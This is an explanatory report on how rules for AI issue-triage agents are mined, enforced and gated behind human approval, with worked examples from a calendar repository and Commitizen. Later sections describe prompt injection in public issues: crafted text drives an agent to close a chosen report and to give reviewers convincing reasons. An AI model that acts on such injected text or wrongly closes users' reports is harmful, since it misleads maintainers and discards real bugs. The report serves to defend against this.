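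Declare4Py limits the problem by checking only activities and pairs of activities that occur often enough, so it can't find rules about rare events. If the calendar maintainers had moved an issue to another repository only twice, it might never check a rule about moving issues, even though the maintainers might well want to forbid the agent from moving them.

The printed constraint, "every issue is closed at least once", doesn't have the problem of untested rules, since an issue can satisfy it only by being closed. It is an unremarkable description of the past. Eight of the ten issues in the calendar log were closed, so it has a support of 0.8 and passes easily.

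The rule is harmful as an order to an agent. Like every existence rule, it is temporarily violated as soon as a user opens issue 412. The agent can label the issue, ask for the version number or leave it for a maintainer without satisfying the rule. Mistakenly closing 412 as a duplicate of 377 would satisfy it immediately. If the program checks for unmet duties before it lets the agent finish, as *MENTOR* does, it would prompt the model to close the issue.

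Treating the end of an agent's run as the deadline would make this worse. A run may last five minutes, while issues in Commitizen's organisation take eight months to close on average, according to Ecosyste.ms.

In Commitizen's contributing guide, triage has three outcomes. A maintainer may close the issue as a duplicate, as invalid, or as something the project won't fix or build. Otherwise, the issue waits for an answer from its reporter or for somebody to implement it. If somebody implements it, the issue closes when the pull request is merged. Every complete path in the guide ends with a closure, so the mined rule describes an issue's whole life fairly well, but it doesn't describe what should happen each time an agent looks at one.

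Many of the closures in the log may not have involved triage. PyStack't stores pull requests as issues, and GitHub uses the same "closed" event for both. Ecosyste.ms counts 1,185 pull requests and 336 issues in the organisation, so most of the 1,459 "issues" in the log are probably pull requests. The organisation has merged 867 of its pull requests, and merging closes a pull request. Most of the rule's support may therefore come from merged pull requests, yet the rule would push an agent to close bug reports.

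Closing issues also makes a project look healthier than it is. In *CPython has 7,154 open issues*, a discussion among Python's developers, one participant argues against closing old issues in bulk because it lowers the number of open issues without resolving the underlying problems. An agent with a duty to close issues would have the same effect.

### From constraint to check

Bala and colleagues write that the DECLARE results "contributed policy checks and approval gating" to the application. The printed constraint can't provide either, because it is an existence rule, which never justifies a refusal, and it doesn't mention approval.

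The constraint's file format makes a check even harder to build, because it has fields for the template and up to two activities but none for the support, the role, or what to do after a violation. BOB couldn't have determined from this entry whether every past issue had followed the rule or only half of them. Declare4Py can list the traces that satisfy each constraint, so someone could have examined the exceptions before turning the rule into a check.

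Other constraints that Bala and colleagues don't print may be more useful. A precedence rule such as "a review comes before any merge" could justify a refusal. They link to a GitHub repository meant to hold the full pipeline and the application, but the code was not accessible there in October 2026. Without it, readers can't tell whether the checks are ordinary code that blocks a request or sentences in a prompt, or whether an approval gate ever stops anything. BOB may have added good checks without being told to, but those would reflect general practice as represented in a language model and owe little to Commitizen's history.

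The issue reporter's specification suggests one real limit. It lists two actions, "summarize_issue" and "ask_for_clarification", and neither can close an issue. If the program offers the agent only those two, the agent can't follow the mined rule, however strongly the prompt is worded. A short list of actions would protect the project better than the constraint would. Bala and colleagues don't say whether the list is complete or whether the code enforces it.

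### Three smoke tests

Bala and colleagues ran three smoke tests, which are quick checks that a program works at all. They used real GitHub issues and chose them to reach different agents.

- A request for more content in the project's readme file went to the technical writer agent, which proposed a documentation task.
- A request for a Python function that prints "hello world" went to the implementation agent. It planned to inspect the repository, make a small change, link it to the issue and prepare a pull request for review.
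- A report that the application crashed when someone uploaded large CSV files went to the bot agent. It proposed the labels "triage" and "needs-review" and wanted to assign a maintainer as reviewer.

Bala and colleagues claim only that the application can read an issue, choose an agent and produce a coherent next step, and the tests support that but little more. The third issue involves large CSV uploads, which a tool for writing commit messages wouldn't need to accept, so at least that issue probably came from somewhere other than Commitizen's tracker. The tests therefore can't show that agents built from Commitizen's history handle Commitizen's issues better than generic agents would.

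The third result suggests that some of that history was lost. Neither proposed label is in Commitizen's contributing guide, which has "issue-status: needs-triage" and "pr-status: wait-for-review" instead. An agent trained on a log without label names couldn't have learned these names. GitHub has reviewers for pull requests but not for issues, so the proposal to assign one may come from a log that doesn't distinguish the two. The crash report went to the bot agent, although the implementation agent was supposed to handle bug fixes. Bala and colleagues call this routing correct without saying what routing would have been incorrect.

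None of the tests included a request for an agent to do something it shouldn't. A more useful test of limits would give the application an issue that resembles an older one, let the model request closure, and record whether the program refused, waited for a person, or closed the issue.

### Ten readers

Ten Master's students, teaching assistants and doctoral researchers from one university rated the specifications of four agents without using the agents themselves. For each agent, they scored five statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) and answered three open questions.

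| Statement | Median |
| --- | --- |
| The specification makes clear what input the agent needs | 4 |
| It makes clear when the agent may act alone and when it must wait for a person | 2 |
| The agent's tasks are easy to identify | 4 |
| If the agent makes a mistake, the specification helps to find the cause | 3 |
| Working with the agent would take little effort | 4 |

The low score for the second statement is the study's most useful result for anyone designing approvals. The technical writer agent had the lowest median, 1.5. If all ten answers counted, five people must have given it the lowest possible score. Bala and colleagues suspect that readers couldn't tell whether this agent publishes its changes or only drafts them. The issue reporter's median was 2.5, also below the middle of the scale.

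Ten students are a small sample, and working maintainers might read the documents differently, but anyone can check this result against the text. Readers were unsure because the issue reporter's printed specification lists things to do and things to avoid but doesn't mention waiting for a person. It also doesn't specify who applies the labels that the agent suggests.

The score for effort is much harder to interpret. Bala and colleagues say they worded this statement negatively to catch people who ticked the same box throughout, and flagged anyone who strongly agreed with both it and the first statement. But the statement they print is positive, that working with the agent would require "minimal cognitive effort". If participants saw that wording, the check flagged people whose answers were consistent. If they saw a negative version, a 4 would mean that the work was hard, unless somebody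 reversed the scores first. Bala and colleagues treat the 4 as favorable, but it's safer to disregard it.

In the open answers, participants liked the idea of agents doing tedious work such as documentation. They also worried that the feature developer and quality engineer agents could send work back and forth forever, and that people would become a bottleneck because they had to check all the output. Some expected agents to act too early, for example by interrupting somebody's draft. The feature developer specification got the best ratings overall, but the application has no such agent because BOB had merged that role into the implementation agent.

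The study also had no comparison. Bala and colleagues considered using standard roles as one, but decided that they would overlap too much with the generated roles for a blind comparison. This concern is reasonable, but it also weakens the argument for the method, because if the generated roles are so similar to standard ones, mining the log may have added little to them. The names of the eight roles also came from a list fixed in advance.

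### Habit and permission

The main objection to the method is that it derives limits on what an agent may do from an event log, which only records what people did. Bala and colleagues call the mined constraints "normative", but someone has to decide whether a frequent event should become an obligation, and the pipeline has no step for that decision.

The difference between what maintainers did and what an agent should do is easy to miss because the two often agree. If maintainers have searched before closing any issue for years, a rule that requires a search is probably a good one. But they may also have closed most reports without an explanation because they were tired, and the log would include that habit too. A habit may also suit a maintainer but not an agent. A maintainer who closes an issue after a glance may remember the earlier fault, and can answer if the reporter objects. An agent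 that does the same has no such memory and can't be held accountable, and it can close a hundred issues this way in a night.

Bala and colleagues still have a good reason to look at the log. Software engineers expect an agent to follow their project's process, and much of that process isn't written down. Bosmans and colleagues make the same point about open source projects, where contribution guidelines describe some of the work but a large part has to be found in the activity records. A new agent with only the guidelines would make mistakes that any regular contributor would avoid. Interviewing the maintainers might reveal the missing rules, but people often can't list all their habits, and a log can show the ones they forget.

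That argument supports using the log to suggest rules, but not installing them before anyone has read them. In the calendar repository, a program could report that eight of ten old issues were closed and that six of those eight had a comment first. The maintainers would reject the first finding as a rule but might adopt the second. This would take perhaps an hour for a small project, and it would leave the decision about permissions to the people entitled to make it.

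Researchers don't treat the problem as solved either. *From Event Logs to Governed Action* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents the step from recorded events to accountable action as an agenda for future work, and notes that the techniques needed for it are still developing separately.

Commitizen has since provided a small example of the gap. In May 2026, somebody used AI models to help audit 30 of the project's open issues and opened pull requests for several of them. There was plenty of precedent for this in the project's history, since outside contributors wrote most of the organisation's pull requests. But according to a policy update in Commitizen's tracker, six of the pull requests, all for new features, were closed and the labels on their issues went back to "needs-triage", because it was up to the maintainers whether to build those features and they hadn't decided yet. The pull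 requests that fixed bugs stayed open. In an event log, both kinds of pull request would have begun with the same sequence of events.

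## Where else can the rules come from, and how well are they enforced?

Maintainers can also write an agent's rules themselves, have a language model turn their contribution guide into checks, or declare a frame, which is a set of boundaries within which the agent chooses its own steps. All three start from a decision about what to allow, and Commitizen's event log didn't contain such a decision. In tests, the strictest enforcement programs blocked every violation their rules described, usually without making agents fail more tasks. It is harder to make sure a rule matches what the maintainers intended.

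Suppose the calendar maintainers require anyone closing an issue as a duplicate to link the original first and then wait three days, so the reporter has time to object. The agent closed issue 405 as a duplicate of 310 on the Monday it arrived. Under the new rule, it would have had to post a link to 310 and wait until Thursday.

### Rules in AgentSpec

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, present a small language for writing such rules by hand. Each rule has a trigger (the event that activates it), conditions to check, and a response to enforce. The calendar maintainers could write:

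```
rule @close_without_link
trigger close_duplicate
check !original_linked
enforce stop
end

rule @close_too_soon
trigger close_duplicate
check !three_days_since_link
enforce user_inspection
end
```

The exclamation mark means "not". The first rule ends the run if the agent tries to close a duplicate without a link. If three days haven't passed, the second requires a person's approval to proceed. A rule can also carry out a fixed action, such as posting the link, or report the violation to the model and have it choose another action.

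The maintainers need two rules because AgentSpec enforces a rule only when all its conditions are true. A single rule with both conditions would catch only closures with neither a link nor a wait, so the agent could link to 310 and close 405 a second later.

The rules also leave most of the work to ordinary code. A programmer has to write "original_linked" and "three_days_since_link" as Python functions. The rule language can't express "before" or "after", but these functions receive the agent's steps so far and can look for an earlier link. A maintainer reading the second rule has to trust that the function counts from the right link. The programmer who writes the function is therefore as responsible for a wrong closure as the maintainer who writes the rule.

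Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on an agent that writes and runs code, using 25 categories of risky request with 30 examples each. The agent tried to run 422 programs, and the rules flagged 333. In two categories the rules flagged nothing because, according to the researchers, the agent's code didn't contain the flaw they had asked for. Without those two categories, the rules flagged 91% of the programs, which fits the researchers' claim of over 90%. The researchers then inspected the flagged programs themselves and allowed 58 as harmless, so about one flagged program in six was a false alarm.

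They also tested a simulated household robot. AgentSpec reduced the share of dangerous instructions it completed from as much as 79%, depending on the category, to zero in all ten categories. The robot's success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. The researchers had written the code rules from detailed descriptions of the risks in the test, so those results are weaker evidence about risks nobody has described.

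### Policy engines

A policy engine is a separate program that other software asks whether to allow a request. One widely used engine is Open Policy Agent, whose rule language is called Rego. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) lists Kubernetes among the systems that work with it. Amazon Web Services released another policy language, Cedar, as open source. In Cedar, the rule about duplicates could be:

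```
permit (
  principal == Agent::"triage",
  action == Action::"closeDuplicate",
  resource
)
when { context.originalLinked && context.hoursSinceLink >= 72 };
```

Cedar refuses any request that no policy permits, so the agent can't close a duplicate early unless another policy allows it. The maintainers can keep this policy in its own file and review changes to it without reading the agent's code.

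But the engine evaluates only the current request and the facts sent with it. The executor has to find the link, work out how many hours have passed, and include both facts. If it mistakenly counts from when the issue was opened, Cedar will apply a correct policy to the wrong number of hours. Cedar also returns only "allow" or "deny", so the executor's author has to decide whether a refusal ends the run, goes back to the model, or goes to a person.

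Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, let rules refer to earlier events directly. Their program, FORGE, records messages, tool calls and results, along with which of these may have influenced which. Its rules use Datalog, a language originally developed for querying databases:

```
Deny(a) :- CloseDuplicate(a, issue, original),
           not LinkedLongEnough(issue, original).
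LinkedLongEnough(issue, original) :-
           Link(issue, original, hours), hours >= 72.
```

The first rule blocks closing an issue as a duplicate unless the second rule finds a link at least 72 hours old. Both rules name the original issue, so a link from issue 405 to some other issue wouldn't count. The Cedar version leaves that check to the executor. FORGE returns each refusal to the agent with an explanation.

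Datalog treats any fact it can't derive as false. If FORGE fails to record the link, it refuses the closure, which is the safer mistake. But under a rule such as "refuse if the reporter has objected", an objection that FORGE fails to record can't block the closure. Palumbo and colleagues' guarantee depends on accurate facts and on a policy that matches the user's intention. The maintainers remain responsible for the policy, and whoever connects FORGE to GitHub is responsible for the facts.

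### From a contribution guide to code

Many projects have already written rules for their agents in plain English. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026), based on a census of 22,854 repositories, estimates that 98.2% of the sets of agent instructions contain at least one rule. A language model could turn these rules into checks, so maintainers wouldn't have to learn a policy language.

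In *ShieldAgent* (2025), GPT-4o first extracts separate rules from a policy document, keeping each rule's scope, definitions and source. It then translates them into temporal logic, so they can refer to earlier events. *VeriGuard* (2025) adds a formal proof that the generated program meets its stated conditions. If an action would break the policy, the program can end the task, block the action, or work out a new plan with the agent.

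A proof can't show whether the conditions match the original sentence. A model might translate "waiting three days" as "the issue is at least three days old". A prover could confirm that the code checks for that condition, but the agent could still link and close a year-old issue in the same minute. This is why *Structured Decomposition* counts a translated policy as correct only if it compiles, passes a style check, allows the requests it should allow, and refuses those it should refuse.

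Wang and colleagues measured how well OpenAI's o1 could write AgentSpec rules. For the code agent, they gave the model a tenth of the risky cases as examples and tested its rules on the rest. The rules caught 87.3% of the risky programs. For the household robot, they report a precision of 95.6% and a recall of 71.0%, which would usually mean that nearly all the actions the rules blocked were dangerous, but that the rules missed 29% of the dangerous ones. The robot figures are hard to interpret, however, because the paper also gives 95.6% as the share of dangerous cases stopped, which conflicts with the usual definitions. For self-driving cars, the model's rules prevented violations in five of eight traffic scenarios, while handwritten rules prevented them in all eight.

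Some of the model's rules were too strict and others too narrow. When told to prevent unsafe pouring, o1 banned all pouring, including watering a plant. In the code test, its rules sometimes protected only the files named in its examples. Similarly, a model translating the calendar rule might forbid closing duplicates altogether, or recognise a link only if the comment contains the words "duplicate of".

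*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* reports a better result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 translated a shop's customer service policy into temporal rules, which the researchers tested with a small model, Qwen3-8B, as the agent. The agent followed the policy in every task and succeeded in 42.1% of them, the same as with handwritten rules. The translated rules tended to include checks that the handwritten ones lacked. Equal scores on 115 tasks are encouraging, but the two sets of rules could still produce different results in cases that the tasks didn't include.

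*Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (2026) also translated rules, on a much larger scale, using Claude Opus 5 to turn 823 mandatory project rules into checks. Every rule produced a check, but that doesn't show how many checks were right. Each check first determines whether its rule applies. A rule that doesn't apply isn't counted as followed, which avoids the vacuous satisfaction that can mislead process mining. The researchers wrote no checks for another 166 rules that covered only what contributors "should" do.

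These checks grade an agent's work after it is done. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) also looks for evidence of compliance in agents' commits, and examines which instructions can be verified that way. Commits wouldn't show whether an agent had waited before closing issue 405, so checking that requires the issue's history.

*TellOnce* (2026) takes more care with doubtful translations. A rule can become a check in ordinary code, a check by a language model, or guidance without a check. If the rule's meaning remains ambiguous, it stays inactive. Before activating a check, the system generates examples that follow the rule, break it, or fall outside it. A separate model call labels them without seeing the expected answers, and the check must give the right result on every example. If one of the examples were an old issue with a new link, it would expose the misreading of "three days".

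The maintainers should test a translation the same way, using a few issues of their own, because they agreed only on the English sentence and its exact meaning came from a model. Unless somebody reviews and accepts the check, nobody is clearly responsible for it. In *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026), a language model drafts the rules, then compares them with the written policy clause by clause and adds any that are missing.

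Translating the rules also takes time, but a project with fixed rules needs to do it only once. In *VIGIL* (2026), enforcing written instructions added an average of 4.38 seconds per recorded run, and 92.5% of that was a single call to a language model to translate them. Storing the translated rules would cut the added time to about a third of a second.

### Framed autonomy

A contribution guide often prescribes steps when its writers care mainly about the result. The research manifesto *Agentic Business Process Management* (Calvanese, Casciani and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes "framed autonomy", in which an agent makes its own decisions within a frame. The frame can cover a single type of agent, a whole process, or an organisation.

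The manifesto distinguishes an operational frame, which describes how to do the work, from a normative frame, which sets out what agents must, may or must not do. Its example is a student assignment that arrives after the deadline. Under an operational frame, the agent looks up the student, records the rejection in a database, and sends an email. A normative frame could replace these steps with one prohibition on deleting the rejected assignment without informing the student. The agent could then send the email before or after updating the database.

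For duplicates, an operational frame would be "post the link, wait three days, then close the issue". A normative frame could be:

> The agent must not close an issue as a duplicate until its reporter has had three days to respond to a link to the original.

This version makes the purpose of the wait clear. The agent may label the issue or ask questions during those three days, and it may decide not to close the issue. But a program can't enforce the sentence until somebody defines what counts as a link and when the three days begin. The DECLARE template precedence(link, close) would still require a link before the issue is closed, but it would omit the three-day wait.

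Calvanese and colleagues consider DECLARE a natural fit for normative rules, but note that people typically use it to constrain how work proceeds, without marking anything as an obligation, permission or prohibition. "Every issue is closed at least once" described Commitizen's past and was then made a constraint on its agents, also without being marked as any of these.

A frame can refer to earlier events, including those involving other agents. If one agent posts links and another closes issues, a frame around the whole process can connect the two actions. The manifesto leaves open how to enforce a frame and what happens after a violation. It mentions a central system as one possibility, such as purchasing software that won't pay an order without a second person's approval. It also proposes rewarding agents for staying within the frame and letting them learn which parts they could give lower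 priority without breaking safety rules. That could help with preferences, but the three-day wait is a limit, and a reward wouldn't prevent an agent from closing an issue on the first day.

The manifesto also treats responsibility as unsolved. A harmful action could be the fault of the software's developer, the organisation that set the frame, the company that supplied the model, or the way several agents interacted. The calendar maintainers could at least record who accepted each rule, as they already do for code changes. The manifesto offers a way to organise rules, but it contains no experiments and so no evidence that framed agents behave better.

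### The cost of enforcing rules about order

Rules that depend on earlier events have been tested more in customer service than in issue triage. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* introduces Agent-C, a program that checks every tool call against the calls before it. If a call would break a rule, the model has to produce another. Agent-C can discard just the faulty part of a call when the model's internal probabilities are available, but with commercial models it has to request the whole call again.

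The researchers used 115 shop tasks and 50 airline tasks, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 playing the customer. A task counted as a success only if the agent completed it and followed the policy throughout.

| Agent's model | Tasks | Followed policy without checks | Success without checks | Success with Agent-C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Shop | 93.0% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Airline | 70.0% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
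| GPT-5 | Shop | 91.9% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5 | Airline | 71.3% | 38.0% | 42.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | Shop | 37.7% | 25.5% | 53.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | Airline | 35.3% | 17.3% | 35.8% |

With Agent-C, every agent followed the policy in every task. The checks didn't increase the number of failed tasks in any row, and they greatly reduced it for the weaker model. Part of the gain comes from the scoring, which counted a task as failed if the agent broke a rule to give a customer what they wanted. Even with the checks, both commercial models failed more than half of the airline tasks.

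According to *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026), checks can help an agent succeed by blocking a wrong change that would have made the task impossible to complete. But strict enforcement doesn't always lead to the most completed tasks. In the Agent-C tests, Qwen3-32B completed 38.7% of the airline tasks under AgentSpec's rules, about three percentage points more than with Agent-C, although it followed the policy in only 79.3% of the tasks.

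The perfect scores for following the policy also depend on what the program recorded. Some actions required the customer's consent, so the researchers gave the agent a tool called "action_confirmed" that adds an approval to the trace. The model controls when this tool is called, and the order check can't verify that the customer agreed.

Enforcement also made the tasks slower. With Qwen3-32B, an ordinary task took 333 seconds on average without checks and 480 seconds with Agent-C, an increase of 44%. With AgentSpec, it took 409 seconds, although Wang and colleagues had measured AgentSpec's checks in milliseconds. Their figure covers loading the rules and testing the conditions, but an agent also spends time on further steps after a refusal. Customer service tasks involve long conversations, so enforcement would probably add less time to triage, but two extra minutes would still be significant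 for an agent with a five-minute limit.

An agent whose action is refused may also have no good way to continue. Soteria (He et al.) addresses this by having the model write a plan before it calls any tools. A verifier checks that each call has valid inputs, that the plan can't get stuck, and that every path through it obeys the rules. In the paper's example, a plan for cancelling a flight reservation checks when the customer booked but not whether any of the flights have already taken place. The verifier rejects the plan, and the model has to repair it. The verifier would likewise reject a plan to link issue 405 to 310 and close it immediately.

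The agent can still depart from an approved plan, so Soteria also checks each call during the run. If it blocks one, it shows the agent the remaining steps of the plan. Across 207 tasks and four models, Soteria's agents never broke a rule, while the highest compliance rate among other systems was 93%. Soteria's agents also completed more tasks than the best alternative in every combination of model and benchmark, by 4.7 to 43.9 percentage points.

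The three-day wait needs a clock as well as an order. A temporal logic with time limits can state the whole rule in one line:

□(close(i, o) → ◆≥3 days link(i, o)),

which means that whenever the agent closes issue i as a duplicate of o, a link between them must have appeared at least three days earlier. Kekatos, Lekidis and Basagiannis (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, tested this kind of logic on recorded runs from three agent benchmarks. The records never included timestamps and rarely included approvals, so the rules could do little more than flag risky types of action. Where the records showed how pieces of information were related, rules about where information came from were better at picking out the risky actions. But nothing protected that part of the record from manipulation, and an attacker could defeat a simple rule of this kind in at least 94%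 of the runs it would otherwise have flagged.

GitHub records when each comment appears, so the calendar maintainers have the times they need. But no run of their agent will last three days, so the agent has to post the link and stop, and a scheduled job has to start a new run on Thursday. If the new run begins with an empty trace, a check that reads only that trace will refuse the closure because it can't find the link. The executor has to load the issue's history from GitHub before the check runs, including any objection the reporter has posted since Monday.

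## Which actions should wait for a person?

The calendar maintainers' three-day wait gives the reporter of issue 405 time to object before the agent closes it, but no maintainer has to look at the closure. They could instead require a maintainer to approve every closure, or let the agent close duplicates immediately and correct its mistakes later. Approval takes someone's time for each action, including the correct ones, so it makes sense only when a mistake would be serious and the reviewer is likely to notice it. A wrong label rarely does much harm, and in one large test, people approving an agent's requests missed most of the dangerous ones.

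### GitHub's automation levels

In July, GitHub (2026) released a public preview of a feature that can hold an agent's changes to an issue until a person reviews them. The agent gives a reason for each change and rates its own confidence as high, medium or low. The repository's automation level determines whether the change takes effect or waits in a panel on the issue.

| Level | What takes effect without review |
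| --- | --- |
| Full control | Nothing |
| Cautious (the default) | High-confidence changes |
| Balanced | Routine, clear-cut changes |
| Full automation | Everything, unless the agent flags a change as uncertain |

According to GitHub's *About rationale, confidence, and approvals for issues*, the feature covers labels, fields, issue types, assignees and closures. In the calendar repository, it would cover three of the six actions, but not comments, requests for information or pull requests.

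GitHub doesn't explain how "routine, clear-cut" corresponds to the three ratings, so maintainers can't tell in advance what the Balanced level will let through. They can also ask the agent in its prompt to suggest certain changes instead of applying them, however confident it is, but this works only if the model follows the instruction.

A reviewer sees the proposed change, the reason and the rating, then accepts or declines. GitHub's *Managing rationale, confidence, and approvals for issues* also describes a button that accepts every suggestion on an issue at once. In GitHub Agentic Workflows, the rating is optional by default. Maintainers who rely on ratings should require them, so that the workflow fails if one is missing.

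The feature is in preview, and GitHub is adding the automation-level setting gradually, so some repositories don't have it yet. Copilot's automations require a paid plan and work only in private and internal repositories, which excludes the calendar repository. But GitHub's advice mentions "a busy public repository", and the ratings also work through GitHub Agentic Workflows and GitHub's programming interfaces. A public project may be able to use the feature that way, but its maintainers should test this first. They shouldn't rely on it to stop an attacker, because GitHub describes approvals as a convenience, not a security control.

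### Confidence and consequences

Suppose the calendar agent runs at the Cautious level and reads issue 412. It has medium confidence that the label "bug" is right, because the report is unclear. It has high confidence that 412 duplicates issue 377, because both mention daylight saving. GitHub holds the label for review but closes the issue.

Closing a report needs a person's approval more than labelling one does, because a maintainer can correct a label in seconds, while a wrongly closed report of a new fault may stay closed for months. The model's confidence rating is a poor way to decide which actions should wait, since it doesn't measure how much harm a mistake would do. The rating also comes from the same model that proposed the change, so the misreading that led to a wrong closure can also lead to a high rating.

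Maintainers can instead decide whether an action needs approval based on what kind of action it is. In the issue tracker Linear, teams choose which of the AI's suggestions apply automatically. Linear's *Auto-apply triage suggestions* (2025) gives the example of a team that accepts every suggested assignee without review, but only certain labels, such as "bug".

Claude Code's auto mode, in which a second model checks the agent's actions in place of a person, also selects which actions to check by their possible consequences. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that reading files and editing files inside the project skip the check, because neither can do much lasting damage and version control records the edits. Shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project all go through the check. One engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* uses the mode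 for all his coding but approves actions himself when Claude Code reviews a pull request on his behalf, because that work affects other teams.

GitHub treats labels as low-stakes in one of its own repositories. GitHub's *Agent of the Day* (2026) describes a run in which a small model labelled two issues without anyone's approval, then published a table of its labels, ratings and reasons. People can read the table afterwards and correct mistakes.

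Closing issues should probably wait for a person. *I let the AI close duplicate GitHub issues* (reneza) describes a developer who let a triage agent close duplicates when its confidence exceeded 0.95. Some closures were still wrong, and the developer went back to closing duplicates personally. This is only one person's experience, but a threshold of 0.95 would allow up to one mistake in twenty even if the model's confidence ratings were accurate.

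### When a review is worth its cost

A simple rule combines the two approaches. Let p be the chance that a proposed action is wrong, c the chance that the reviewer notices a wrong action, L the loss if a wrong action takes effect, and r the cost of one review. Without an approval gate, the expected loss per action is pL. With a gate, the maintainers always pay r and still lose L whenever a mistake gets past the reviewer, so the expected cost is r + p(1 − c)L. The gate pays when this is less than pL, which simplifies to

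p × c × L > r.

As an invented example, suppose that 5% of the calendar agent's proposed closures are wrong, each wrong closure takes up 60 minutes of people's time, and a review takes one minute.

| Action | p | c | L (minutes) | p × c × L | r (minutes) | Does the gate pay? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Close, careful reviewer | 0.05 | 0.8 | 60 | 2.4 | 1 | Yes |
| Close, inattentive reviewer | 0.05 | 0.3 | 60 | 0.9 | 1 | No |
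| Add a label, careful reviewer | 0.20 | 0.8 | 2 | 0.32 | 1 | No |

Over 100 closures, the careful reviewer spends 100 minutes and catches four of the five mistakes, which saves 240 minutes. The inattentive reviewer spends the same time but saves only 90 minutes. Labels aren't worth reviewing, even though the agent gets them wrong four times as often, because each wrong label wastes so little time.

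Dividing both sides by c × L gives the error rate above which a review is worth doing. With a careful reviewer, that rate is about 2.1% for closures and 62.5% for labels. A repository that uses one confidence threshold for both will review far too many labels or far too few closures. The confidence rating can still help choose which actions of the same kind to review, if high-confidence closures are wrong less often than other closures.

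An action can still be unsafe when a gate would lose more time than it saves. The expected time lost to the 100 closures is 300 minutes without a gate and 310 with the inattentive reviewer. The maintainers could lower p with a policy check, such as refusing a closure when the earlier issue is itself closed. They could lower L by making it easy to reopen an issue. If they displayed issues 412 and 377 side by side and cut the review to 20 seconds, even the inattentive reviewer would save time overall. Or they could remove the agent's ability to close issues.

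The rule doesn't account for reviewers sometimes rejecting correct actions, or for the time correct actions spend waiting for review. L should also include the time that reporters and users lose. A maintainer who counts only the minute it takes to reopen issue 412 would conclude that no closure ever needs review.

### When an attacker chooses the input

The rule uses averages over ordinary issues, which don't apply to issues an attacker chooses. The stranger who wants issue 398 closed has picked the report whose closure does the most harm, so L is far above average. The stranger can also revise the text until the model complies, so p may be close to 1 for that issue even if the agent is right on 95% of other issues.

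The attacker can influence c too. The injected text might lead the model to give the reviewer a convincing reason and a high confidence rating. Somebody could also open dozens of real duplicates first, so that the maintainer is approving closures without much thought when 398 comes up.

As c approaches zero, so does p × c × L, and under the rule the action gets no gate. A reviewer whom the attacker can fool indeed offers no protection, but the expected loss is then almost all of L. In such cases, the maintainers should consider the worst thing the agent could do and prevent it in code, for example by letting the agent close only the issue that started the run.

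Low attack success rates in tests don't change this. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an outside evaluation of 72 prompt injection scenarios, each run ten times. None of the attacks worked on three recent Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% worked on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with a similar safeguard. Both results are averages over a fixed set of attacks. If attempts were independent and each had a 5.83% chance of working, an attacker who made twelve would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once, and anyone can open twelve issues in a public repository.

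### How often models get triage wrong

For ordinary issues, p depends on the action, the project and the model. *LabelMate* (Johnston, Noei and colleagues, 2026) used small models to label issues from 30 popular GitHub repositories. The program first derived a list of 275 labels from older issues. For each new issue, it searched for similar older ones and offered the model only a relevant part of the list. Another language model judged the labels right 89.84% of the time, so the figure doesn't show how often the projects' maintainers would have agreed.

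Johnston and colleagues also tried labelling without a fixed list. One model produced 8,020 different labels for 13,210 issues and used more than 60% of them only once. A declared list of labels therefore helps accuracy as well as security.

Models make more mistakes on harder questions. In *An Empirical Study on Improving LLM-Based Issue Classification through Domain-Informed Analysis*, Gupta, Wright and Rodríguez-Pérez (2026) asked six models to sort 428 closed issues from JavaScript projects into three groups: bugs in the project's own code, bugs with an outside cause (such as a change in another library), and reports that weren't bugs. The best combination of model and prompt was right 81.5% of the time. Across all models and prompts, 24.3% of the answers were wrong.

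The models misclassified 12.2% of the bugs in a project's own code and 50.6% of those with an outside cause. Their most common mistake was to decide that a bug with an outside cause wasn't a bug. An agent that closed issues because of that classification would discard reports of real bugs. In the calendar repository, for example, a change in a third-party time zone library could cause a bug that the agent would dismiss this way.

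Gupta and colleagues then had models decide first whether a report described a real bug, and then where the bug came from. The best version reached 82.7%, but its first step still dismissed about one real bug in ten. All these tests gave the models the whole discussion, including the maintainers' comments. A triage agent reads an issue soon after somebody opens it, before any maintainer has commented, so its task is probably harder.

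Error rates also vary between projects. *Applying Large Language Models to Issue Classification* (2025) tested a GPT model trained further on each repository's issues. For Bitcoin's main repository, it correctly labelled 89 of 100 bug reports but only 62 of 100 questions. For TensorFlow, a machine learning library, it correctly labelled 82 bug reports and 91 questions. The calendar maintainers would learn more from checking 100 of their own agent's labels than from either result.

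There is less evidence about duplicates. The code editor Zed has an automated job, *Track duplicate bot effectiveness*, that examines bug and crash reports when they close, so that the project can measure how well its duplicate bot works. *How we closed 1,500 GitHub issues in one month* (Hernanz, 2026) describes using an agent to reduce the backlog of Next.js, a framework for building websites, which had 2,244 open issues in August 2026. Only some of these were duplicates. The agent investigated each issue for an average of 30 minutes. It searched related issues and code changes, tried to reproduce the fault where necessary, looked for evidence against its first conclusion, and gave a score from 0 to 100 for how confidently the issue could be closed.

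The agent had read-only access, so maintainers reviewed its evidence and closed the issues themselves. By early September, the project had closed 1,462 issues, 278 of them as duplicates, and had reopened three (0.2%). This rate includes only mistakes that both the agent and the maintainers missed and that somebody then contested, so it isn't the agent's error rate. Some reporters of old issues had surely stopped following them, and the 14-day period for requesting a reopening hadn't ended for the most recent closures. The total also includes some issues that maintainers closed outside the review.

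### What "high confidence" means

When a well-calibrated model states 80% confidence, it is right about 80% of the time. GitHub's ratings must be at least somewhat calibrated to direct reviewers to the right changes.

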